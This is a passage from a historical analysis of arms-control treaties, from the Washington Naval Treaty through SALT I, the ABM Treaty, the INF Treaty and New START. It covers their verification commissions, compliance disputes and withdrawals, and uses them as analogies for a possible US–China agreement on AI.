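That compromise split the Japanese navy. Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief of the naval staff and no relation of Kato Tomosaburo, the delegate at Washington, objected to the cruiser ratio and tried to take his case to the Emperor. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition grew through the 1920s, especially on the naval general staff. Kato Tomosaburo might have contained it, but he had died in 1923. The Japan Society's review of Asada's work describes a long struggle between ministry officials, who favoured keeping the treaties, and staff officers, who wanted a large fleet. The staff officers gained influence in the 1930s, after the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931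 had damaged Japan's relations with the West.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would terminate the treaty. Its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system. Japan now proposed a common upper limit for all navies, although Kato Tomosaburo had told the conference in 1921 that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to those of Britain and the United States. Saito said that Japan would discard half its fleet to get a common limit, according to the newspaper report *Full Security*. Such a limit would have favoured Japan, which could keep its ships close to home while Britain and the United States had other oceans to cover.

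The limits and the freeze on Pacific bases ended on 31 December 1936. Britain had suggested renewing the freeze separately, but American officials refused because the freeze had been a concession in return for a naval agreement that Japan no longer wanted.

### Did the ranking or the politics end it?

The bargain may have failed because it froze a ranking that Japan came to reject. Kato's 1921 warning that the ratio would rankle supports this reading, as does Saito's note. The published figure of 60% also gave the treaty's opponents something simple to campaign against for years. But 60% was probably more than Japan would have had after an unlimited race, and its prospects in such a race were still poor in 1934. The case therefore doesn't fit neatly with the theory of commitment problems. The bigger change was in who made naval policy in Tokyo.

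The other reading is that the treaty prevented more than a decade of battleship building and ended because of politics that no commission could have fixed. With a handful of agreed exceptions, the parties started no capital ships for 15 years. How much money this saved is less certain, because Congress might have cut the American programme anyway and some of the money went into cruisers. Relative to income, Japan probably saved the most.

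A commission would have been useful for handling complaints about overweight ships. It might have noticed the cruiser problem earlier, though any cap on cruisers would have meant bargaining over rank again. It probably could not have kept Japan in the treaty, because the governments had just spent two months discussing the Japanese position in London and already understood it. Politics therefore explains the end of the limits better than the ranking does, although the ranking gave Japanese opponents of the treaty their best argument.

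### The treaty as a warning about AI

In 2026 the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, cited the treaty to argue that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding. Its *AI Dialogue with China* says that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building warships without restriction while its former partners remained constrained.

After Japan gave notice that it was ending the treaty, the limits bound it for two more years and then expired for every signatory on the same day. Britain laid down its first new battleship the next day, 1 January 1937. The United States followed that October, about a week before Japan started the *Yamato*. In 1936, after Japan had walked out of the talks, Britain, the United States and France signed a further treaty that limited the size of individual ships but let them match any outside country that built bigger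 ones.

R Street's point about habits is stronger. Years of designing ships to fit the treaty did shape the Western navies, and such effects outlast the rules that caused them. The building of cruisers also supports its claim that the treaty redirected competition. An AI agreement that capped only one kind of training would similarly encourage states to compete through the kinds it left uncapped.

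R Street's explanation for the treaty's failure is weaker. It blames poor verification and how little states lost by defecting, but battleships took years to build in yards that foreigners could watch, and Japan left by giving two years' written notice. R Street also observes that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, which is a serious obstacle to an AI treaty but did not cause the naval treaty to end.

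## SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the Standing Consultative Commission

On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned almost all defences against long-range missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers on each side for five years. Together they are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. Unlike the naval powers of 1922, the two governments set up a permanent commission, which was still meeting 25 years later.

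### The trade

If one country can shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival will build more missiles to get through, and the first country will then want more interceptors. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made this argument to Congress in June 1972, according to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents.

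The ABM Treaty (1972) let each country defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also banned missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. In 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one in North Dakota, which Congress soon closed. A hundred interceptors could not stop an attack by more than a thousand missiles, so both populations remained exposed.

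The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. The submarine figures below come from NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. The agreement gave no totals for land-based missiles, so the land-based figures are the usual estimates of what each side had in silos or under construction.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
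| Launchers on submarines, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Launchers on submarines, highest level allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could exceed its starting number of sea-based launchers only by retiring an older launcher for each new one, so its total number of launchers could not grow.

The United States accepted about 650 fewer launchers partly because the agreement did not count warheads. It had begun to deploy MIRVs (several warheads on one missile that can each hit a different target), and the Soviet Union had not. An American submarine with 16 Poseidon missiles counted as 16 launchers but could carry about 160 warheads. The freeze also left out bombers, of which the United States had far more. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), a set of notes American officials used for briefings that May, says that the agreement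 interrupted Soviet programmes but "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)".

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to two, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. Congress was less happy with the launcher numbers and asked the president to make sure the next treaty did not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

### Whether Safeguard worked as a bargaining chip

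In March 1969 the Nixon administration proposed Safeguard, a missile defence system with 12 sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on paying for the first of them, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. Nixon and Kissinger wanted a limited defence but also hoped to trade restrictions on it for limits on Soviet missiles, whose number was growing quickly.

Moscow preferred to limit defences alone, which would have let it keep modernising its missiles. It formally proposed a defences-only agreement as a first step in December 1970, according to *Nixon and Arms Control*. Washington insisted on covering offensive missiles too. The deadlock lasted until May 1971, when the two governments agreed to combine a treaty on defences with partial limits on offensive weapons.

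There is some evidence that Safeguard gave the Americans leverage. Soviet negotiators told them it worried Moscow. In January 1970 the State Department warned that if Congress refused to expand the system, the Soviets might lose almost all incentive to accept mutual limits. After the signing, the deputy secretary of defence, Kenneth Rush, called the system a "catalyst" for the agreements.

But the Soviet Union had its own reasons to give up on missile defence. In April 1970 the Americans offered to limit each side to defending its capital. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, which would have helped him ask Congress for more sites, but the Soviet delegation quickly showed interest. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, then worried that news of this would leak and turn Congress further against Safeguard. That August, CIA analysts reported that the Soviet Union had already scaled back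 its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it had realised that a determined attack could overwhelm the system.

The American ABM system was also losing value as a bargaining chip. By 1972, according to the briefing notes, Congress would not fund the full system under any circumstances, and even a four-site version tended to win support only as something to trade away. If legislators fund a programme only for that purpose, a rival can reasonably expect that, if it waits, they will stop.

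Safeguard therefore probably did little to persuade Moscow to limit defences. It did more to help Washington get a freeze on launchers in return for the limit on defences that Moscow already wanted. The freeze was a modest concession, since it let the Soviet Union finish the silos it was building and put newer missiles in old ones. Few Soviet records are available, so it is hard to know whether Moscow would have accepted a freeze without Safeguard.

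### Arms control as a way to compete

Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build Safeguard rather than trade it away. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, writes that they expected American electronics and computing to produce a much better missile defence than anything the Soviet Union could build. By the autumn of 1969, however, they had concluded that Congress would not pay for 12 sites. They began to support a strict limit on missile defences because it would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress would allow the United States.

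They changed their minds the next summer, when a Senate debate suggested there might be money for more sites to protect missile silos. In 1971 the Pentagon asked for four American sites against one Soviet site. Later it proposed placing thousands of small interceptors beside American silos while the Soviet Union kept only its defences at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would never accept unequal terms, and the treaty allowed both sides the same number of sites.

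Laird and Packard won several concessions. The United States could operate a base, continue testing, and research new kinds of defence, and it could leave the treaty at six months' notice. Other American officials had argued for a total ban, which would have been easier to verify because any test would have been a violation. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could build a large defence later, once the technology and the mood in Congress had improved. In Maurer's account, the compromise was possible because the two groups had different time horizons, so officials who thought missile defence was dangerous could get firm limits at once while those who wanted to compete kept their options for the future.

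Maurer's *Competitive arms control* (2022) extends the argument to SALT as a whole, arguing that a central purpose of the talks was to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) finds the same approach in the 1980s, when American negotiators called the Soviet Union's largest missiles destabilising and played down the threat from their own accurate new weapons.

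The evidence for this is stronger for the Pentagon than for the White House. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a biographical chapter on Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, presents Nixon and Kissinger as indifferent to the details and eager for a deal before the 1972 election. Kissinger seems to have had mixed aims. In a May 1969 memo, he told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The U.S. edge in MIRVs did not last. Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads, so the frozen launcher numbers favoured Moscow once it had MIRVs too. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* concludes that SALT I spurred the arms race and led to a sizable buildup.

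### How the Commission worked

The two delegations agreed on the need for a permanent joint body in their first round of talks in 1969, long before they agreed on any limits. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, and the two sides also used it for the Interim Agreement. The best public account of its early work is the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). It contains a State Department history of each dispute and the transcript of a secret hearing with the first two American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal and Robert Buchheim.

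Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy, and sent whatever advisers it wanted. Graybeal had spent 14 years at the CIA, and his first Soviet counterpart was a general. The commissioners met in Geneva at least twice a year and took turns chairing. Either could call an extra session, and they could write to each other between sessions.

An American complaint went through several steps:

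1. Intelligence agencies noticed something that might break the rules.
2. Officials from several departments studied the evidence and set out options, including how to raise the matter without revealing intelligence sources.
3. The president decided whether to raise it.
4. The American commissioner put the question to the Soviet commissioner, who took it back to Moscow. Graybeal believed that sensitive questions reached the Soviet leadership.
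5. The Soviet side could explain, offer information, change what it was doing, or deny that there was a problem. The two sides could also write a clearer rule.

The Commission had no neutral members and no power to rule that either party had broken the treaty. It also could not impose sanctions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. Article XIII let the parties "consider" questions about compliance and provide information "on a voluntary basis", so neither had to open a site or hand over a document. The Commission could discuss amendments, but changing the treaty required ratification.

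The Standing Consultative Commission's regulations allowed it to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners consented. Graybeal thought this privacy let the two sides clear up a doubtful case before outsiders declared a violation. Buchheim added that the Soviet delegates would put up with almost any accusation in private but reacted badly to public ones. However, confidentiality also meant that voters heard detailed charges of Soviet cheating in the press and only general assurances from the government.

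The Commission spent most of its time on practical rules and only a small part on compliance. It had to work out, for example, how to dismantle a launcher so thoroughly that restoring it would take longer than building a new one. The two governments signed rules for this in July 1974, and Graybeal estimated that these rules contained about 80% of what the Americans had first proposed.

### Disputes in the 1970s

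In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union building extra silos of a new design, which would break the ban on new launchers if they were for missiles. In the Commission, the Soviet side explained that they were hardened control centres for launching missiles from other silos. The United States kept watching, using satellites and other intelligence to check this explanation. As more evidence came in, it concluded that the explanation was true, and it closed the matter in early 1977.

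The United States also suspected in 1973 and 1974 that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking long-range missiles during tests. The ABM Treaty banned testing air-defence equipment against such missiles, because a country could otherwise turn its anti-aircraft network into a missile defence. When the Americans raised this in early 1975, the Soviet side denied any such test and argued that the treaty allowed radars for safety and measurement at test ranges. The Americans had announced that exception themselves in April 1972. "That one may have hurt us," Graybeal told the senators. The tracking stopped soon after the complaint, perhaps because of it or perhaps because the Soviet Union had finished its tests. The Soviet Union did not have to admit anything.

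The most serious Soviet complaint was about the opaque shelters over American missile silos. From 1973 each covered about 2,700 square feet, up from 700 at most. The United States maintained that the shelters only kept out the weather, but cut their size almost in half in 1977. The Soviet side objected that they still blocked its satellites' view. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, and the SALT II treaty, signed that June, banned any silo shelter that impeded verification.

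In early 1976 the Soviet Union missed the deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers that it was replacing with new ones on submarines, and admitted this before the Americans could raise it. It promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more submarines with replacement missiles on sea trials until it had done so. The State Department's history reports that it kept both promises. CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* found, however, that of 67 launchers due to be dismantled by early October 1976, at least 39 were fully dismantled. At the sites of another 20, the work was essentially done but some equipment remained. Graybeal described the missed deadline as the only clear Soviet violation he knew of. A CIA official at the hearing had no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than it was allowed.

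Graybeal and Buchheim had reason to defend the Commission, because they had led its American side and the Senate was then considering SALT II. But they were speaking in secret to senators who could consult classified files, and the State Department's history includes the unresolved cases.

One of these was the SS-19, a new Soviet missile. The Interim Agreement banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the two sides had failed to agree on what counted as heavy. The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet delegation rejected. The SS-19 was much larger than the missile it replaced, and the United States raised the issue in the Commission in early 1975. The two sides soon dropped it there because negotiators were already bargaining over the same definition for SALT II. Graybeal thought that using both forums could lead the United States to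 "buy the same horse twice". SALT II eventually defined a heavy missile as one larger than the SS-19, so the Soviet Union kept its missile.

*Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that such gaps in definition were deliberate, because they protected Soviet weapons that were about to be tested. Graybeal's testimony supports this for the SS-19. He believed that Soviet negotiators had refused the American definition because they knew how big the missile would be. The dispute was over how powerful a force the Soviet Union could have, so it was a matter for bargaining and consultation could not settle it.

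### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so the rule gave each side advance notice if the other began to prepare a nationwide defence.

In the summer of 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The United States raised the radar in the Commission that autumn. The Soviet side replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The building closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere, but the Soviet government kept to this explanation for years.

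The Commission was already struggling. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that Ronald Reagan's administration played down its role between 1981 and 1985, and that press allegations of cheating made useful discussion harder. In January 1984 the administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a series of violations, including the radar. Reagan had also announced a large missile defence research programme in 1983, and his lawyers later reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow more testing in space. Although the Soviet explanation of the radar was false, Moscow therefore had reason to suspect that Washington was looking for an excuse to leave the treaty. It also made accusations of its own about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

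The Soviet position began to shift under Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 Moscow let three members of Congress visit the radar site and then suspended construction. In 1988 the United States said it could not conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and the next month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the ABM Treaty. Soviet officials later explained that the military had chosen the site because building on frozen ground farther north would have been slower and more expensive.

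Six years of diplomatic complaints, in the Commission and elsewhere, had not produced this admission. Gorbachev wanted better relations and a new arms treaty, and the United States had made the radar an obstacle to both. This fits the enforcement school better than the managerial school, which expects parties to settle most disputes by talking. But American pressure can't fully explain the public admission, because Moscow could have torn down the radar without confessing. The admission also reflected Gorbachev's wider effort to break with the secrecy of earlier Soviet governments.

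The treaty text helped somewhat. It regulated where a radar stood and which way it faced, so the United States did not have to prove what the Soviet military meant to do with the radar.

### The American withdrawal

The Commission kept working after the Soviet Union dissolved. In the 1990s the United States wanted better defences against shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty limited only defences against long-range missiles, but the same equipment might work against both. In 1997 the American and Russian presidents reported that their delegations to the Commission were negotiating a line between the two kinds of defence (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). That September the two sides signed a deal that would allow defences as long as nobody tested them against targets flying faster than five kilometres a second. Russia ratified it, but Bill Clinton never sent it to the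 Senate, where he feared it would fail.

George W. Bush wanted to defend the whole country against a small attack, for example by North Korea, but Article I of the treaty banned a nationwide defence. Clarifying the rules could not resolve this conflict. Russia could have agreed to change them, but it still saw the treaty as a source of stability. The treaty had also lost much of its value for the United States, which had limited its defences in 1972 partly to slow a Soviet buildup. By 2001 Russia's arsenal was shrinking and its economy was weak.

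Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that Bush gave notice of withdrawal to Russia and three other former Soviet republics on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty six months later. It used the withdrawal clause that Pentagon and White House officials had insisted on in 1972. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that was meant to cut long-range nuclear weapons but had never entered into force.

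## The INF Treaty, 1979 to 2019

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to destroy all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. NATO had spent four years threatening to put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe and four more deploying them. Many people credit those missiles with producing the treaty, so the case is a good test of whether pressure produces restraint, as advocates of maximum pressure on China over AI hope it will.

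### NATO's threat and its offer

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile and more accurate and carried three warheads. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) explains that American officials were not especially alarmed, because the United States could already retaliate with its long-range weapons. West European leaders were less sure that an American president would risk an attack on New York to defend Bonn. In 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, called on NATO to respond.

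On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers adopted what became known as the dual-track decision. The United States would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles, each with one warhead, and would offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. In their communiqué (NATO, 1979), the ministers called a commitment to deploy the "foundation" for serious negotiations and promised to review how many missiles NATO needed in light of the results. Deployment would not start until late 1983. The missiles were partly a bargaining chip, though they were also meant to reassure the allies. Leonid Brezhnev had offered to freeze the SS-20 force at 120 if NATO rejected the American missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

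In November 1981 Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and their predecessors, including those in Asia. Bohlen and colleagues find mixed motives behind the proposal. It appealed to European voters, and some of its supporters liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, and instead proposed a limit of 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft for each side in Europe. British and French weapons would have counted toward the American limit, leaving no room for the new American missiles.

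In 1982, the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The United States would have 300 slow cruise missiles and no Pershing IIs, and the Soviet Union would have 225 SS-20 warheads. Neither government supported it.

Moscow had a reason to hold out, because European protesters might stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions. Nearly three million people demonstrated across Europe in October 1983, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. But the host governments went ahead, and the Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November, as the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany. The two sides held no INF talks in 1984.

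### What the two sides gave up

The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. That October he dropped the demand for compensation for British and French weapons. At the Reykjavik summit a year later, he offered to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe and keep about 100 warheads in Asia, but only if Reagan accepted limits on his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Reagan refused. In February 1987 Gorbachev separated the two issues, and by July he had agreed to give up the missiles in Asia and all shorter-range missiles too.

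| Missiles destroyed by 1991 | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

These figures come from the National Security Archive (2019). The gap in warheads was wider, since the Soviet total included 654 SS-20s, which each carried more than one warhead. A limit of zero had the advantage that the two sides didn't have to agree on a ratio, which had been a major source of trouble at the Washington naval conference in 1921.

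Both sides gave up less than it might appear. They could keep the missiles' warheads and guidance systems, and the treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft. Frank Carlucci, the US secretary of defence, told the Senate that Moscow could still aim its long-range missiles at Europe.

### Why Moscow accepted

Gorbachev's memoirs provide some of the best evidence that the deployments mattered. In a passage quoted in *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), he wrote that the treaty had "removed a pistol held to our head". The Pershing II could hit Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, and Soviet officials thought it could reach Moscow, though the Americans disputed this. Bohlen and colleagues add that Moscow never showed any willingness to sign a treaty that would let American missiles stay, and conclude that it preferred to give up its own.

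The timing fits this explanation poorly, because Moscow made no major concession for almost two years after the missiles arrived. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* reports that Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had "backfired". Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* notes that Gorbachev also denied being overawed by American military power. Former Soviet leaders could be expected to deny that American pressure had worked, but Gorbachev also had a reason to make his remark about the pistol, since he was defending a treaty that some of his own officers had opposed.

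The pressure also had drawbacks. According to the National Security Archive, some people in Moscow saw the dual-track decision as the "last drop" and felt they had nothing left to lose by invading Afghanistan, which the Soviet Union did later that month.

A second explanation is that Soviet policy changed. Gorbachev thought the arms race was dangerous and was ruining the economy, and he wanted calmer relations with the West so he could pursue reforms at home. Savranskaya and Blanton trace part of this shift to the 1970s, when Soviet military planners realised that a nuclear war in Europe would wipe out their advantage in conventional forces. Economic strain helps explain why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, but not why he started with these missiles, most of which the Soviet Union had already built and paid for.

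The Soviet decision to separate INF from missile defence mainly explains the treaty's timing. By early 1987 Soviet scientists had persuaded Gorbachev's circle that SDI was unlikely to work. On 25 February his adviser Alexander Yakovlev sent him a memo urging him to negotiate INF separately, arguing mostly from American politics. The Iran–Contra scandal over secret arms sales had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, so Moscow had to act soon if it wanted any agreement with him. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, agreed the next day. Yakovlev's memo is better evidence than a memoir because he wrote it to influence the decision. But it cannot explain why Gorbachev was willing to give up intermediate-range missiles in Europe, because he had already offered to do so at Reykjavik.

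If pressure was the main cause, Soviet offers should have improved as deployment approached, whoever was in charge. They did improve somewhat, from Brezhnev's offer of only a freeze in 1979 to Moscow's offer under Yuri Andropov, in the autumn of 1983, to cut 572 warheads if NATO cancelled its 572 missiles. But the later offer may have been aimed at European voters, and it would still have left the Soviet Union with SS-20s and the United States with no comparable missiles.

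If Gorbachev's outlook was the main cause, he should have made similar offers where he faced less pressure, and he did. In June 1986 the Soviet Union proposed cutting conventional forces in Europe by a quarter and got no reply. In 1987 he agreed to destroy 239 new SS-23 missiles, although the Soviet side put their range at only 400 kilometres and the United States had no equivalent. His defence minister called this a "state crime". But Gorbachev faced some pressure over the SS-23 too, because George Shultz, the US secretary of state, had warned that the United States would otherwise deploy similar missiles.

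The best evidence of why Moscow agreed to the treaty would be records of what Soviet generals told the leadership about the Pershing II between 1983 and 1986, but the General Staff's archives remain closed. Even those records could not show what Gorbachev would have done if NATO had never deployed its missiles. Most likely, the deployments gave Moscow a reason to make concessions, and it took a new leader to make them. NATO had also made clear from the start what Moscow could do to have the missiles removed.

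### Inspectors and a commission

The treaty required each side to declare how many missiles and launchers it had at every base. Inspectors then checked these declarations and watched the missiles being destroyed. They could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, then 15, then 10, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

A Soviet factory at Votkinsk made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed. The missile's first stage was practically identical to that of the banned SS-20, so up to 30 American inspectors monitored what left the factory. The Soviet Union insisted on the same right at an American plant in Utah, although that plant posed no comparable problem.

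The two governments also discussed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets were willing to go further than the Americans, who had to consider their own secret sites, and the final treaty limited inspectors to certain places. Coe and Vaynman's argument that states fear what inspectors will learn fits American caution better than Soviet willingness, which probably reflects how far Gorbachev had already decided to open up.

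The inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. It allowed three years for destroying the missiles and ten more years of inspections, while the ban itself had no time limit. This schedule made sense for confirming that a known stock of missiles had been destroyed, but it left no inspectors to look for a new missile later.

The treaty also created the Special Verification Commission, modelled on the Standing Consultative Commission of the SALT agreements. Either side could call a meeting to "resolve questions relating to compliance" or agree on improvements. It met 26 times in its first 13 years, according to International Information Programs, a US government site, and the parties made 16 amendments to the inspection procedures. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took over its seat. With no inspections to manage, the commission fell idle,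 meeting in 2003 and not again until 2016.

### The 9M729 dispute

In 2008 Russia began testing a new cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed sea-launched or air-launched cruise missiles to be tested from land, at any range, if they were fired from a fixed launcher built only for testing. In 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how Russia had exploited this exception. It first fired the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

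American analysts needed years to connect the tests. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014, but gave few details at first. Russia denied any violation and complained about the lack of evidence. It acknowledged the missile only after the United States named it in late 2017, and then said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range.

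Russia also accused the United States of three violations. It said that target missiles used in American missile defence tests were intermediate-range missiles, that armed drones counted as cruise missiles, and that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that its own legal reviews had found all three programmes compliant.

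The commission discussed the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress. By the first meeting, Russia was about to deploy the missile. The commission had no power to issue a ruling or send inspectors, and inspectors might not have settled the matter. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which nobody can tell by looking at the missile, and a test flight can stop short of that distance. *Krasnoyarsk* (Krepon, 2019) compares the missile with the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, since Moscow denied both violations. But satellites could photograph what was wrong with the radar.

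In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused, because a demonstration could not prove the missile's maximum range, and insisted that Russia destroy it. The offer might at least have resolved the complaint about Romania. But better definitions could not have settled the main disagreement, because Russia wanted to keep the missile.

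Later evidence supports the American charge. The Straits Times' *Ukraine images indicate Russia used missile at heart of nuclear pact collapse*, a Reuters report from 2026, describes debris from Russian strikes that independent experts identified as coming from the 9M729. Ukrainian prosecutors say one of these missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres in October 2025. Russia could have improved the missile after the treaty ended, so this does not prove how far it could fly in 2015.

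Washington had tried pressure again in December 2017, when it began research on its own land-based missile and promised to stop if Russia complied. This threat was much weaker than NATO's in 1979 because it came with no deployment date and no country willing to host the missiles. In June 2019 NATO said it had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe.

### China outside the treaty

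China had never been a party to the treaty, and it built many missiles of the kind the United States and Russia had given up. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, then a senior Russian minister, told the US secretary of defence, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter China, Iran and Pakistan. Later that year Vladimir Putin proposed opening the treaty to all countries, and the United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. Bohlen and colleagues note that China considered its conventionally armed missiles essential to its security, and that Russia made little effort to persuade anyone to join.

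When Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, he cited both Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. China probably played a smaller part than Gassert and colleagues suggest when they say historians may come to see the treaty as a casualty of American and Russian efforts to contain China. Russia could have cited concern about China to withdraw openly on six months' notice, whereas testing in secret let it develop a missile while the United States remained bound. China did make leaving more attractive to the United States, so Trump might have left even if Russia had destroyed the 9M729, as his secretary of state demanded that December. Russia did not destroy it, and the United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019. Both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

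## New START and the decline of inspected agreements

After the INF Treaty ended in 2019, the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, was the only agreement still limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev had signed it in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. It capped long-range weapons and let each side's inspectors count warheads on the other's missiles. This system ran smoothly for nine years, then broke down, mostly because of the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

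### Limits and routine

New START allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and to own up to 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) explains that the 800 limit was meant to prevent breakout, since a country with many spare launchers could quickly load them.

Equal limits spared the two governments an argument over rank like the one in the 1920s. But the treaty did not cap Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons or the number of American missile defences, and each side later complained about the other's exemption.

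The figures for 2018, when the limits took full effect, come from the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms control. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in an American law journal, gives the later figures, which are the last that each government declared before mid-2023.

| | Limit | Russia, Feb. 2018 | United States, Feb. 2018 | Russia, Sept. 2022 | United States, March 2023 |
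|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,444 | 1,350 | 1,549 | 1,419 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 527 | 652 | 540 | 662 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 779 | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Every March and September, the two governments exchanged databases of their forces and bases. Each missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and its owner had to notify the other side when it moved or entered or left service. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications, or almost six a day.

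Each side could also make 18 inspections a year. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked warheads. At a missile or submarine base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this up to ten times a year.

If Russia had put an undeclared warhead on 10% of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of catching at least one such missile, and twenty checks over two years would have had an 88% chance. Inspectors would probably have missed a handful of extra warheads, so the inspections were better at deterring large-scale cheating than small excesses.

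The two countries carried out 328 inspections in total. They had completed 252 by February 2018, the most their quotas allowed over seven years.

### The Bilateral Consultative Commission

The treaty's consultative body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, had to meet at least twice a year and had met 19 times by February 2023. It could change the treaty's technical protocol but not the parties' substantive rights and obligations, according to the U.S. State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010).

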